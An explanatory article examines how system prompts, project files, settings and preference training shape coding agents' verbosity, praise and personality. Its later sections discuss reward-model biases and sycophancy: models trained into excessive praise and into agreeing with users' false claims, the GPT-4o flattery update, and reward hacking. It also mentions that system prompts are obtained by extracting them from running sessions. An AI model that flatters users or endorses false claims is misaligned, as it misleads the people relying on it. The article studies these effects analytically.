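# Where a coding agent's output style comes from: system prompts and model training

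## What output style is and which layers produce it

A coding agent is a language model and its surrounding software, which together read and edit code and run commands in a loop. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and the agent inside the Cursor code editor. Their replies can read quite differently. One agent might report every step, while another works silently and ends with two lines. Some open by complimenting the question. Output style is how much an agent writes, how often it praises the user, and what personality its wording conveys.

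Part of that style comes from instructions written by the product's maker, and part comes from habits the model learned in training. Readers can rarely tell which from the output alone, because a two-line reply looks the same whether someone asked for brevity or the model would have been brief anyway.

### Where style appears in a single task

Suppose a developer types, "The invoice export crashes on 29 February, please fix it." The agent writes a sentence about what it will check first. It searches the repository, opens the file that handles dates, and writes another line when it finds the bug. Then it edits the function, puts a comment above the changed line and runs the tests. It may also save a Markdown file describing the fix, which the developer didn't ask for. It ends with a message about what changed.

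Narration is the text an agent writes between actions (OpenAI calls such messages preambles), and the final message is the text that ends its turn. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026), an article from Anthropic's Claude Code team, sorts the agent's output into thinking, tool calls and text to the user. A tool call is a structured request, such as "edit this file", that the surrounding software carries out. The agent writes code comments and Markdown files through tool calls, so an instruction that shortens the chat text may not shorten them.

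According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, when the Cursor team tested GPT-5 before its release, they found its status updates and closing summaries too long and its code too terse to read easily, with single-letter variable names throughout. The team adjusted the two separately. They set the model's verbosity setting to low, which kept the chat text brief, and added a line to the prompt asking for high verbosity only in code and coding tools. Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Opus 5* likewise has separate headings and instructions for reply length, narration and the length of files on disk.

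Verbosity therefore has to be measured separately in each place. Suppose one agent writes 300 words of narration and a 50-word final message, while another writes no narration and a 350-word final message. Their total word counts are equal, but only the first keeps its user informed during the task. Each place also needs its own unit. Words per tool call is a sensible measure for narration, since a long task offers more occasions to write, but comments call for something like comment lines per hundred lines of new code.

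### Praise and personality

Praise means positive remarks about the user or the user's work. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) divide it into praise of the person ("You're brilliant"), the process ("You thought through this carefully") and the outcome ("That's a strong argument"). They score the intensity of each praising sentence from 0 to 1 and add up the scores across a reply. Sympathy does not count, because a sentence such as "I understand why you feel that way" doesn't evaluate anything.

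People can apply this definition fairly consistently. Two of the authors sorted 1,909 sentences into the three kinds of praise or none, with a kappa of 0.624 (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). Whether praise is *excessive* is harder to judge, since that depends on how good the work was and what one expects of the person. Two experienced schoolteachers, given only the definition of praise, reached 0.581 with each other and an average of 0.454 with the authors. A plain count of praise is therefore the safer measure.

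Praise is also distinct from agreement with what the user claims. If a user asserts that 18 − 12 = 5, a model can call the user brilliant and answer either 5, which agrees with the claim, or 6, which doesn't. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for this separation inside open models. They averaged a model's internal activations over answers with praise and subtracted the average over answers without it to get a "direction" for praise. When they added that direction to the activations as the model wrote, praise became more frequent and agreement hardly changed. Steering along the direction for agreement with false claims had little effect on praise. Most of their material was simple arithmetic and facts with praise inserted artificially, although they report that the separation also held in free conversations over several turns. The study didn't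 measure coding agents, but it gives a good reason to expect that a change that stops an agent from agreeing too readily may not reduce its compliments.

Personality covers word choice, warmth, humour and recurring phrases. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5*, a guide to one of its 2026 models, separates personality, which is how the assistant sounds, from "collaboration style", which is how it works (when it asks questions, how much it assumes and when it checks its results). The two are easy to confuse in a coding agent because a model that asks before every edit can seem polite or timid. Recurring phrases are the easiest part of personality to count. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* includes a sample instruction against stock expressions such as "delve" and "Bottom Line:", and warns that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, may repeat phrases across sessions.

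### What the model receives

A coding agent's harness is everything except the model: the loop, the tools, the prompts and the settings. Some papers call it a "scaffold". *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which compares the source code of eleven harnesses, describes an agent as a model plus a harness.

When the developer presses enter, the harness packs several texts into one request and sends it to the model. In a typical harness these are:

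1. The system prompt, which holds the standing instructions that the harness sends with every request.
2. The tool descriptions, which explain what each tool does and when to use it. These can alter the instructions as well. In Pi, a small open-source harness, each tool contributes its own guidelines to the system prompt, so the prompt changes with the set of tools.
3. Project instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, whose text the harness adds to the model's context. Usually the developer or a colleague wrote them. Google's Gemini CLI merges files of this kind from the user's home directory, from extensions and from the project.
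4. The conversation history, with the agent's own earlier messages and the results of its tool calls.
5. The user's request.

The layers in this list can overlap. Barbaste and colleagues found that Pi and Mistral Vibe both place the text of AGENTS.md inside the system prompt. A developer may attribute a trait to the product when it comes from a line someone added to the repository months ago. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra may be more sensitive to instructions in such files than its earlier models were, and strongly recommends that developers audit the files.

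The request also includes settings, two of which affect style. The first is effort. Anthropic offers up to five levels, from `low` to `max`, depending on the model. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as a behavioural signal rather than a strict budget, and says it applies to thinking, tool calls and text. At lower effort the agent makes fewer and terser tool calls, but the visible reply does not reliably get shorter. OpenAI's counterpart, `reasoning_effort`, controls how hard the model thinks and how readily it calls tools. Mühlbacher, writing for FutureSearch, says that OpenAI's and Google's settings mainly cap the thinking, while Anthropic's also governs how thoroughly the model acts. OpenAI's mention of tool calls suggests that this is a difference of degree.

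The other setting is verbosity, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 to influence the length of the final answer, not the thinking. Its values are `low`, `medium` and `high`. OpenAI says it also affects the level of detail but sets no hard limit on length. A separate token cap sets a hard limit by cutting the output off. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* recommends keeping the prompt stable and changing this parameter instead of rewriting instructions. A prompt can still override the parameter for a particular kind of output, as Cursor did for code.

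The same setting value can have different effects on different models. OpenAI states that `low` verbosity produces shorter answers on GPT-5.5 than on GPT-5.4. Defaults also differ between models. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high effort and Claude Opus 5.5 to medium, so a developer who switches from one to the other without setting the effort level changes both the model and the effort.

### How a habit gets into the weights

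A model's weights are the billions of numbers that turn input text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pre-training, developers adjust the weits until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. In Hallie's example, a well-trained model gives `fetch` a high probability after `const x = await` and `banana` almost none. The pre-trained model can continue text in nearly any style, including that of a curt forum post or a chatty tutorial.

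Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant using example answers, preferences between answers, and rewards (often from a second model that scores answers automatically). It adjusts the weights to make the favoured kind of answer more probable. If answers that open with a plan are consistently favoured, the model will tend to open with one even when no prompt mentions plans. Sometimes the developer intends this effect. For example, OpenAI says that it trained GPT-5 to give plans up front and progress updates between tool calls. Anthropic trained its models to respond to each effort level, and that behaviour is also stored in the weights. The weights are fixed once training ends, so a system prompt or project file can steer the next answer but doesn't change them.

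A model's default style is the style it uses when no instruction asks for one. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5's default style as efficient, direct and task-oriented, and says that GPT-6 Astra tends toward detailed, formatted responses. OpenAI is describing its own products here and gives no measurements to support the descriptions. Users of a coding agent seldom see the default style on its own, because the harness has nearly always sent instructions first.

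### Notation for the question

Write θ for the model's weights, s for the system prompt, x for the user's request, and c for all the other context: tool descriptions, project files, history and, for convenience, the settings. The agent's output y is then a draw from a probability distribution:

y ~ p_θ(y | s, c, x)

The output is a draw because the model assigns a probability to each possible next token and the software picks from the likely ones, so the same request can yield different wording on a second run. In a coding task, the harness repeats the draw after every tool result, and c grows each time. y stands for everything the agent writes before its turn ends.

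A style score f(y) turns that output into a number. It might be the word count of the final message, or the summed intensity of praise. Since a single y proves little, the useful quantity is an average over many draws:

F(θ, s) = the average of f(y) over a fixed set of requests x and contexts c

The set has to stay fixed because style depends heavily on the subject. In the praise tests by Vennemeyer and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessive praise in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning and 0.3% of replies about chemistry. The tests didn't cover programming, so neither figure can be used to predict a coding agent's rate.

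With s′ as a second system prompt and θ′ as a second model, the question of where style comes from divides into three differences:

- prompt effect: F(θ, s′) − F(θ, s)
- model effect: F(θ′, s) − F(θ, s)
- interaction: [F(θ′, s′) − F(θ′, s)] − [F(θ, s′) − F(θ, s)]

The interaction is how much the prompt effect changes when the model changes. Suppose model A writes final messages of 200 words, or 100 words when the prompt includes a line asking for brevity. Model B writes 120 words without the line and 100 with it. The line removes 100 words from A's messages and only 20 from B's, so the interaction is 80 words. Someone who compared the two models only with the line in place would see no difference in length, and might wrongly conclude that their messages are also equally long without it.

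Cursor's system prompt had a passage urging the model to be thorough when gathering information. The passage worked well with older models, but GPT-5 already gathered context readily, and the passage often led it to run repeated, needless searches on small tasks, so the Cursor team softened the wording.

These differences determine which parts of an agent's style will carry over when a developer builds her own tool on the same model. Suppose she likes one coding agent's brisk reports. If the briskness comes from the vendor's system prompt, she has to write the instruction herself. If it comes from the weights, her tool will probably have it too, unless something in her own prompt or project files counteracts it. Where the prompt and the weights interact strongly, she can't predict much from either one alone and has to test the combination. Anthropic's guide to Opus 5 includes a small example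 of an instruction that doesn't carry over. Claude Code adds its own guidance on when to delegate work to subordinate agents, but only with its preset system prompt, so a developer who supplies a custom prompt must add such guidance separately.

Switching models in a product's menu won't give her the answer either, because the system prompt can change along with the model. OpenCode, a popular open-source harness, chooses among nine base prompts according to the model's name, and Codex keeps separate instructions for each generation of OpenAI's models. When the model and prompt both change, the difference she sees is F(θ′, s′) − F(θ, s), which is the sum of the prompt effect, the model effect and their interaction.

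## What coding agents' system prompts say about style

Nearly every maker of a coding agent tries to shorten its replies. Barbaste and colleagues read the main system prompts of eleven harnesses and found explicit instructions about length in nine. Pi's prompt has a single line, "Be concise in your responses." OpenCode's default prompt limits replies to fewer than four lines and adds that one-word answers are best. Mistral Vibe's prompt sets a guideline of under 150 words of prose for most tasks, and in April 2026 it still opened with a warning that users found the model too verbose.

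### How four large harnesses word their instructions

Codex's prompt for GPT-5.2 includes the phrase "concise, direct, and friendly". In the GPT-5.6 prompts, OpenAI moved its guidance on length into a section about personality. Claude Code's prompt for customers contains general guidance. Anthropic includes numeric limits, such as 25 words between tool calls, only in builds for its own staff, as an experiment.

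Gemini CLI's prompt is stricter. It limits output to fewer than three lines and bans "mechanical tool-use narration", according to *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026), a study of contradictions in three of these prompts.

The base prompt of OpenHands, an open-source agent, doesn't mention length. Its developers add instructions for concise replies and short preambles only for GPT-5 family models, so they apparently see length as a problem with particular models. OpenCode's developers likewise left the four-line limit out of their prompt for Claude, so users who switch from Claude to a model that gets the default prompt also get the limit.

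Some makers also forbid particular phrases. Barbaste and colleagues found two such lists, one from Mistral that includes "Great!", "Absolutely!" and "Happy to help!", and one in OpenCode's prompt for GPT models that rules out openings such as "Got it". For a time, Claude Code's prompt had a broader rule against "over-the-top validation or excessive praise", with "You're absolutely right" as an example. It is easy to check whether a model follows a phrase list, but a model can follow Mistral's and still open with similar praise, such as "Nice catch".

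### Correcting the model or designing the product

In *How System Prompts Define Agent Behavior*, a February 2026 article written with the software company nilenso, Drew Breunig compared the prompts of Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, OpenHands and Kimi CLI, using a tool that splits a prompt into passages by topic. Over a third of the tokens in Cursor's prompt for GPT-5 are about personality and steering, while Kimi's prompt has almost nothing about personality. The other four emphasize roughly the same instructions, in differing proportions. The share of text on a topic is a poor guide to its influence, since a single line about brevity could change an agent's output more than a page about character.

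Breunig gives two reasons for the differences. Some instructions correct the habits of a particular model, a practice he calls model calibration. Others define the user experience, such as how talkative or independent the agent should be. A calibration instruction is therefore a clue to a habit other developers may see in the same model, while an instruction about user experience is a choice made for one product.

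The rules about code comments seem intended to adjust the models' default behavior. Anthropic told Claude Code to add no comments unless the user asks, and Cursor's developers ruled out comments on trivial or obvious code. Google told its model to add comments "sparingly" and never to talk to the user through them. Breunig thinks the companies are all trying to correct the same habit, which models picked up from the many conversational comments in public code. He also reports that Claude Opus 4.5 reasons in code comments when its thinking is switched off.

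Still, different prompts could share a rule for different reasons. *Weird system prompt artefacts*, a companion article from nilenso, suggests that Google's developers may have seen a model making notes to itself and taken them for messages to the user. It also suggests tutorial code as a source of the habit, and describes all its explanations as conjecture. Programmers may also simply dislike cluttered code, in which case the rule is partly about user experience.

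Breunig groups Codex with Claude Code as harnesses that permit comments only on request, but the prompt recommended in OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* is less strict. It allows a brief comment before a complex block of code and says such comments should be rare. OpenAI keeps several Codex prompts, so both accounts may be correct for different models.

Developers occasionally record why they wrote an instruction. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, sends extra instructions about tool use to GPT, Gemini and several other model families, but never to Claude. Barbaste and colleagues found comments in its source code where the developers cite failures they had observed in particular models. Cursor's developers wrote in its prompt that users love smaller headings and find the largest size "overwhelming". The nilenso author guesses that this came from user feedback or product data.

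### Codex's friendly and pragmatic personalities

Codex users can choose a personality, and the harness inserts the passage for that personality into the system prompt. OpenAI's prompting guide includes the full friendly passage and a brief description of the pragmatic one. *Old prompt (left), new prompt (right)*, an unsigned and undated comparison of two Codex prompts, includes the opening sentences of the pragmatic passage.

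| | Friendly | Pragmatic |
|---|---|---|
| Role | A teammate who values team morale "as much as code quality" | "A deeply pragmatic, effective software engineer" |
| Manner | "Warm, encouraging, and conversational", with frequent check-ins | "Direct, factual statements", without unnecessary detail |
| Remarks about the user | "Affirm progress"; "frequently point out the strengths and insights of others" | Fewer "social flourishes" |
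| Intended use | Onboarding, ambiguous tasks, higher-stakes changes | Users who know the workflow and want results |

The most direct request for praise is the instruction to "frequently point out the strengths and insights of others", which applies whatever the quality of the work. The instruction to affirm progress would produce praise of the process or the outcome, such as "good progress on the tests". Under a third instruction, a model that suspects the user is wrong should explain its concerns "while noting valid points", so it is likely to compliment the user when it corrects them.

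Other instructions in the friendly passage are to show empathy, use light humour and never be curt. These would make the agent sound warmer but wouldn't necessarily add praise. The instruction to "check in often" would probably also add narration.

The pragmatic passage has changed over time. GitCode's *Open Interpreter 的 Pragmatic 人格提示词*, a Chinese article about another agent that uses Codex's templates, quotes a version written for GPT-5.2-Codex. That version describes collaboration as "a kind of quiet joy", while the version in the comparison has "direct, factual statements" in the same place. Two people who chose "pragmatic" may therefore have used different instructions.

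Codex has a third setting, "none", which disables personality instructions, according to OpenAI's *Codex app settings*. In February 2026, Codex contributor Ahmed Ibrahim added a description of the mechanism to *protocol v1*, a document in Codex's source code. The harness replaces the placeholder for the personality passage with an empty string and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged.

In *chore(core) gpt-5.2-codex personality template*, Hurd (2026) rewrote the text around that placeholder. His version includes a ban on emojis, one-line answers for simple tasks, and a request to walk the user through big changes. All of this remains when the user selects "none", so the setting doesn't reveal the model's default style, but users can compare the same model with and without the friendly passage.

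Even this comparison depends on the template. The documentation of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reproduces a newer Codex template that has a description of "a curious, rich personality" written directly into its text, so emptying a placeholder would not remove it.

OpenAI's *Config basics* explains that users can set the personality in a configuration file or change it during a session with the command `/personality`. Many will never have chosen one. The change *feat(core,tui,app-server) personality migration* kept existing users on the pragmatic personality and made the friendly one the default for new users. Two colleagues with the same model and the same version of Codex could therefore see different amounts of praise because one had installed it earlier.

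### Contradictions within prompts and with project files

A long prompt written by many people can contain instructions that contradict each other. Mason divided Claude Code's prompt into 56 blocks and checked pairs of them for conflicts and repetition. He found 21 problems. Four were direct contradictions about a task-list tool, which the instructions in one section were to always use and those in others were to never use. Thirteen were repetitions. Some rules, including the one on emojis, appeared in two or three places with slightly different wording.

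He also had a series of language models read the prompts of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI and note anything interesting, which produced 152 findings. One is that Gemini CLI's prompt requires a one-sentence explanation before every tool call but also has the three-line limit and the ban on mechanical narration. Mason concludes that the agent can't follow all three instructions in any task with several tool calls.

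"Can't" may be too strong, because a single sentence before each tool call fits within the limit if the limit applies to each message separately. If it applies to the whole turn, the agent reaches the limit after a few calls. A model could reasonably read the rules either way, so one might narrate steadily while another writes little under the same prompt. Mason assembled the Gemini prompt with every optional feature switched on, so a given session may not contain all of these rules.

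In a corrected version from October 2026, Mason says that no one recorded a verdict on each of his 152 findings, so the share of false ones is unknown. He also analysed only the text, without running the agents to see how they resolved the conflicts.

Project instruction files can also conflict with the system prompt. For example, a team's AGENTS.md might require the final message to list every changed file, while the system prompt asks for a one-line answer. Mason found that none of the three prompts fully specifies which source of instructions takes priority. Mistral Vibe's prompt is clearer. It ranks instructions in seven levels and places the project's file above the prompt's ordinary defaults, so the agent in this example would list every changed file.

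Codex prompts have ranked these instructions differently over time. *System Prompt of Codex*, a copy of a prompt from 2025, ranks direct instructions in the prompt above AGENTS.md, so the team would get one line. A later template ranked the user's instructions first and put system instructions and AGENTS.md together below them, which doesn't settle this case. Hurd deleted that ranking in February 2026 and didn't add another to the template.

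Training also affects which instructions the model follows. OpenAI says it trained the model to follow project files closely, and that Codex inserts each file as a separate user-role message before the user's request. The model may therefore follow a project file over conflicting instructions even where no written rule gives the file priority.

### Where the published texts come from

People obtain system prompts from public source code, from installed software packages, or by extracting them from a running session, and each method has its own weakness.

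| Harness | Source of the text | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Published package (Mason), source code that circulated in March 2026 (Barbaste and colleagues), extraction (Breunig) | Later releases may differ, and some sections reach only Anthropic's staff |
| Codex CLI | Public repository | OpenAI's servers can now supply a newer prompt than the repository's |
| Gemini CLI | Public repository, as code that assembles the prompt | The result depends on the model and on optional features |
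| OpenHands | Public repository | Some instructions depend on the model |
| Cursor | Extraction | The source is closed, and the prompt varies by model |

A public repository is the easiest source to check, but the text in it may be out of date. Barbaste and colleagues found that the Codex repository still contained old prompt files that no code used. The harness now takes its prompt from a list of models that it refreshes from OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI can change an agent's style without users installing anything.

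Breunig says his extracted prompts are "not 100% canonical", because many harnesses assemble the text from pieces to suit the task. He considers them representative because repeated extractions were consistent and matched public examples. Mason's recordings of 49 Claude Code sessions in March 2026 support him, since only the section about the user's environment (such as the working directory and the date) changed within a version. In Mistral Vibe, however, an experimentation service chooses among variants of the prompt, so an extraction from one user's session might not match another's.

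Published comparisons of the length of Claude Code's prompt seem to contradict each other. Mason counts 78,000 characters, against 22,000 for Codex CLI, while Breunig says Claude Code's prompt is less than half as long as Codex's. Mason's count includes the definitions and usage instructions of more than 15 tools, which the harness put in the prompt text in that version. Breunig doesn't specify what he counted, but if he left the tools out, that would explain much of the gap.

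Tool definitions may not explain the whole difference. If Breunig's Codex prompt was about as long as Mason's, his Claude Code prompt had fewer than 11,000 characters, and the tools would have to account for most of the remaining 67,000. Mason classifies 35% of the older prompt as tool definitions, but he appears to be counting sections and paragraphs, which vary in length, so his percentage can't be converted into characters. In a later version, Anthropic moved most tool definitions from the prompt text to a separate part of the request, so the prompt text would have become shorter even if the model still received the same instructions.

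### What the text cannot show

The wording of an instruction doesn't show whether it corrects a habit the model still has, asks for something the model would do anyway, or has no effect. According to nilenso, Claude Code kept giving effusive validation despite the rule against it. Anthropic then seems to have removed the rule, along with the rest of the section on tone, when it released Claude Opus 4.6. The author attributes the removal to better training. That is plausible, but Anthropic would also have had reason to remove a rule that never worked.

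Barbaste and colleagues face the same difficulty with Codex. OpenAI dropped its instructions against doing more than the user asked from the newest prompts. Barbaste and colleagues suggest that the models had absorbed the norm, but they studied source code and didn't test the models' behaviour. Makers may also drop a rule because they have changed their minds about what they want. Mistral, for example, deleted a rule against saving changes to the project's version history without permission, and now tells its agent how to save them.

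The absence of an instruction can also mislead readers about where a style comes from. For Codex models before GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI advised developers to remove requests for preambles and progress reports, because these could make the model stop before finishing the task. The system produced its own updates anyway. OpenAI then tuned GPT-5.3-Codex to open with a short acknowledgement and plan, and to report at least every six steps or ten tool calls. An agent built on this model may therefore report regularly even if its prompt does not tell it to. Its replies may also be short because the user chose low verbosity in the Codex configuration file.

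Some prompt text is wrong about the software. OpenCode's description of its editing tool includes a warning that the tool will return an error if the model hasn't read the file first, but Barbaste and colleagues found no such check in the code.

OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality* claims that developers can "reliably steer" tone and verbosity with such instructions. The guide has four sample personalities, each with one reply to a different request, but it includes no replies written without them for comparison. Under the "Efficient" personality, a request for a tomato soup grocery list produced a plain list of ingredients, which the model might well have written without the instructions.

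## How preference training makes answers longer and more flattering

Many of the prompt instructions above are meant to shorten replies and reduce praise, presumably because models tend to be wordy and flattering without them. One likely source of these habits is preference training, the part of post-training in which a model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. Even if nobody intends to reward long or flattering answers, this training can turn a slight preference for them among the judges into a strong habit.

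### From comparisons to a trained model

Preference training starts with a model writing two answers to the same request and a judge picking the better one. The judge may be a person or another AI model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that an AI model can judge far more answers than a person can, but it passes on its own biases.

The developers then train a reward model on many such choices. It gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the judges' choices through the Bradley–Terry formula:

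P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time, and as the gap between scores grows, the higher-scoring answer should win more often. Only the gap matters, so adding 5 to both scores doesn't change how often each answer should win.

Finally, the developers train the assistant to write answers that score highly. They also penalise it for moving away from the model it started as, since the reward model becomes unreliable on answers unlike those it learned from. Training tries to maximise

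average reward − β × D(p, p₀)

Here p gives the probability of each answer from the assistant, and p₀ gives the probabilities from the starting model. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the assistant's answers y. It is zero when the two models behave identically. β sets the price of moving away. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the best possible solution:

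p(y) is proportional to p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Suppose a developer asks what a function does, and the model has two possible answers with the same content, one of 40 words and one of 120. At the start it gives each of them half the time. One judge in ten always picks the longer answer and the rest choose at random, so the long answer wins 55% of the comparisons. The reward model can match this with a gap of 0.2:

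σ(0.2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2)) = 1 / (1 + 0.819) = 0.55

With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the long answer by e^(0.2/0.1) = e² = 7.39. The odds were 1 to 1 and become 7.39 to 1:

share of long answers = 7.39 / (7.39 + 1) = 0.88

The judges preferred the long answer 55% of the time, and the model now gives it 88% of the time, although the extra 80 words contain no new information for the user.

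The penalty keeps the share of long answers below 100%. If the short answer scores 0 and the long one 0.2, the quantity that training maximises is 0.100 at the start, 0.143 with 88% long answers and 0.131 with only long answers. A higher β would keep the model closer to its starting point. With β = 1 the share would be 55%, the same as among the judges, and with β = 0.05 it would be 98%. The share also depends on the starting model. If that model had given the long answer only 20% of the time, the share after training with β = 0.1 would be 65%. Two companies could therefore use the same reward model and produce assistants whose answers differ in length.

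Lamparth and colleagues also point out that multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing β by it. Doubling the rewards in the example would raise the share of long answers from 88% to 98%, but the reward model would rank every pair as before, so a test that checks only the ranking would not detect the change. Real training doesn't reach the ideal solution exactly, so these percentages illustrate the mechanism and don't predict the behaviour of any product.

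### How reward models score length

According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, Singhal and colleagues found that reward gains during preference training came largely from longer answers, and traced this to the reward models.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models favour length for its own sake, using pairs of answers meant to differ in only one feature. The features studied were length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, with 100 questions for each. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions had been through a rewrite. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with the scores of four open reward models and the choices of three commercial models acting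 as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs and the answer with a list in 89.5%. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. The 60.1% figure doesn't measure the size of the reward gap between the two answers, so it can't be used in the formula above to predict how long a trained assistant's answers would be.

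The pairs weren't perfectly matched either. In the sample pair for length, the short answer names three benefits of exercise. The long one adds "30 minutes a day", mentions cortisol and uses more technical wording. Some of the apparent preference for length may therefore come from the added detail.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the cause in 2,500 comparisons from the training data for all four reward models. When only one of two answers had a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. A reward model could easily learn from this to favor lists for their own sake. In the controlled pairs, the five exaggerated features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward model's, so the reward model favored features that people slightly disliked.

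Newer reward models can instead be biased toward shorter answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, where an answer can become longer without becoming less correct. Each question had a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a verbose version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is the original or the verbose version.

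An older model, based on a network called DeBERTa, usually scored the correct answer above the incorrect one when the correct answer was verbose, but did no better than chance when the answers were of ordinary length, so it was apparently rewarding length. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was verbose, and sometimes gave a concise wrong answer the higher score. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. Length bias can therefore favour short answers too, and an assistant trained with one of these newer models might become too terse.

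This result may not extend far beyond mathematics. On RewardBench 2, a test with more varied requests, the scores of one of the newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, still rose with length, with a rank correlation of 0.27 compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. Longer answers to those requests may have been better. The verbose mathematics answers also came from a small model that was told to pad them, so they may have been clumsy as well as long.

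Fein and colleagues also found that each reward model gave slightly higher or lower scores to text that resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in magnitude, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some of those language models. Training could therefore affect an assistant's personality by reinforcing turns of phrase because they are typical of another model, whether or not users like them.

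### Why correcting one bias can strengthen another

If answers are too long, developers can subtract points for length, but Lamparth and colleagues show that this can change other features of the answers.

In a second invented example, a model can write either a long answer with careful qualifications or a short, confident one. Before training, it writes each half the time. The reward model gives 0.2 for length and 0.1 for confidence, so the long answer leads by 0.1. With β = 0.1, the trained model writes the long answer 73% of the time. If the developers remove the 0.2 for length, the confident answer leads by 0.1 and its share rises from 27% to 73%, although the reward for confidence hasn't changed.

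The shift happens because this model's longer answers tend to be more cautious. If it had started out equally likely to write all four combinations of long or short and careful or confident, the correction would have left the share of confident answers at 73%.

Lamparth and colleagues produced a similar shift in a real model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open chat model, using a Skywork reward model and GRPO, a method in which the model writes several answers to each request and training makes those that score above the group's average more probable. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from each answer's score per 100 tokens and trained four models at each level.

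| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Mean stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Neither accuracy on multiple-choice questions nor measured sycophancy changed significantly. Without the penalty, stated confidence and trivia accuracy stayed where they were before training, so the penalty must have caused the changes.

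A plausible explanation is that qualifications make answers longer, and reward models already give qualified answers lower scores. Fein and colleagues found that their reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty. A coding agent trained to write shorter final messages might similarly leave out a warning that it couldn't run one of the tests, but the experiment didn't cover coding.

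Length may also be related to agreement. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In every post they used, other Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. Replies that sided with the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjustment for the model and the post. Disagreeing tactfully probably takes more words. A length penalty could therefore encourage agreement, although the training experiment showed no clear sign of this.

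Such side effects are easy to miss because developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, while an assistant trained with it will write different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from the fixed collection alone can reliably separate a successful correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere. To tell the difference, developers have to examine the answers the assistant writes after training with the corrected reward model and measure features other than the one they targeted. The researchers reviewed 30 published methods for correcting such biases, and none came with all the evidence needed.

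### Rewards for praise and for agreement

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the three commercial AI judges chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time. The four reward models favoured it about as often as people did. An assistant trained on AI judges' choices could therefore become more sycophantic than one trained on people's.

These results don't show whether the judges liked the praise or the agreement. The researchers define sycophancy as agreeing with the user's opinions, but their sample answer also compliments the user on an "insightful question".

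Fein and colleagues tested agreement separately. They selected questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favoured the wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. They tried to remove this bias by deleting a "direction" for agreement from the models' internal activations, but couldn't do so without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

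Praise seems easier to isolate, at least inside assistants. In the steering experiments by Vennemeyer and colleagues, increasing praise hardly affected agreement. They also compared the directions for these behaviors, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the early layers, the directions for agreeing with true claims and with false claims were almost identical, at about 0.99. By layer 25 the score had fallen to about 0.07. The score between praise and either kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 in every layer. The researchers found the same pattern in other models, including GPT-OSS-20B and two Llama models.

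However, ordinary preference training may not separate praise from agreement. If judges tend to pick answers that agree with and compliment the user, it will reward both.

Recent models still praise too much, according to a measure published by Vennemeyer and colleagues in 2026 that accounts for the quality of the work and the user's expected ability. Praise was excessive in 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. In moral reasoning, GPT-5.4's rate was 53.9%.

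The researchers tested finished models, so they can't say how much of the praise came from preference training. By their standard, a coding agent that congratulates an experienced programmer on a one-line fix would probably be giving too much praise. The cause might be its training, or a prompt such as the one for Codex's friendly personality.

Developers who want to penalise flattery during training also need a way to detect it. When Vennemeyer and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to identify excessive praise, it scored 0.700 against human labels, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their own measure scored 0.919. A reward based on a general instruction to "mark down flattery" might therefore miss much of it.

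### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of training that made a model flatter its users is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The details come from OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

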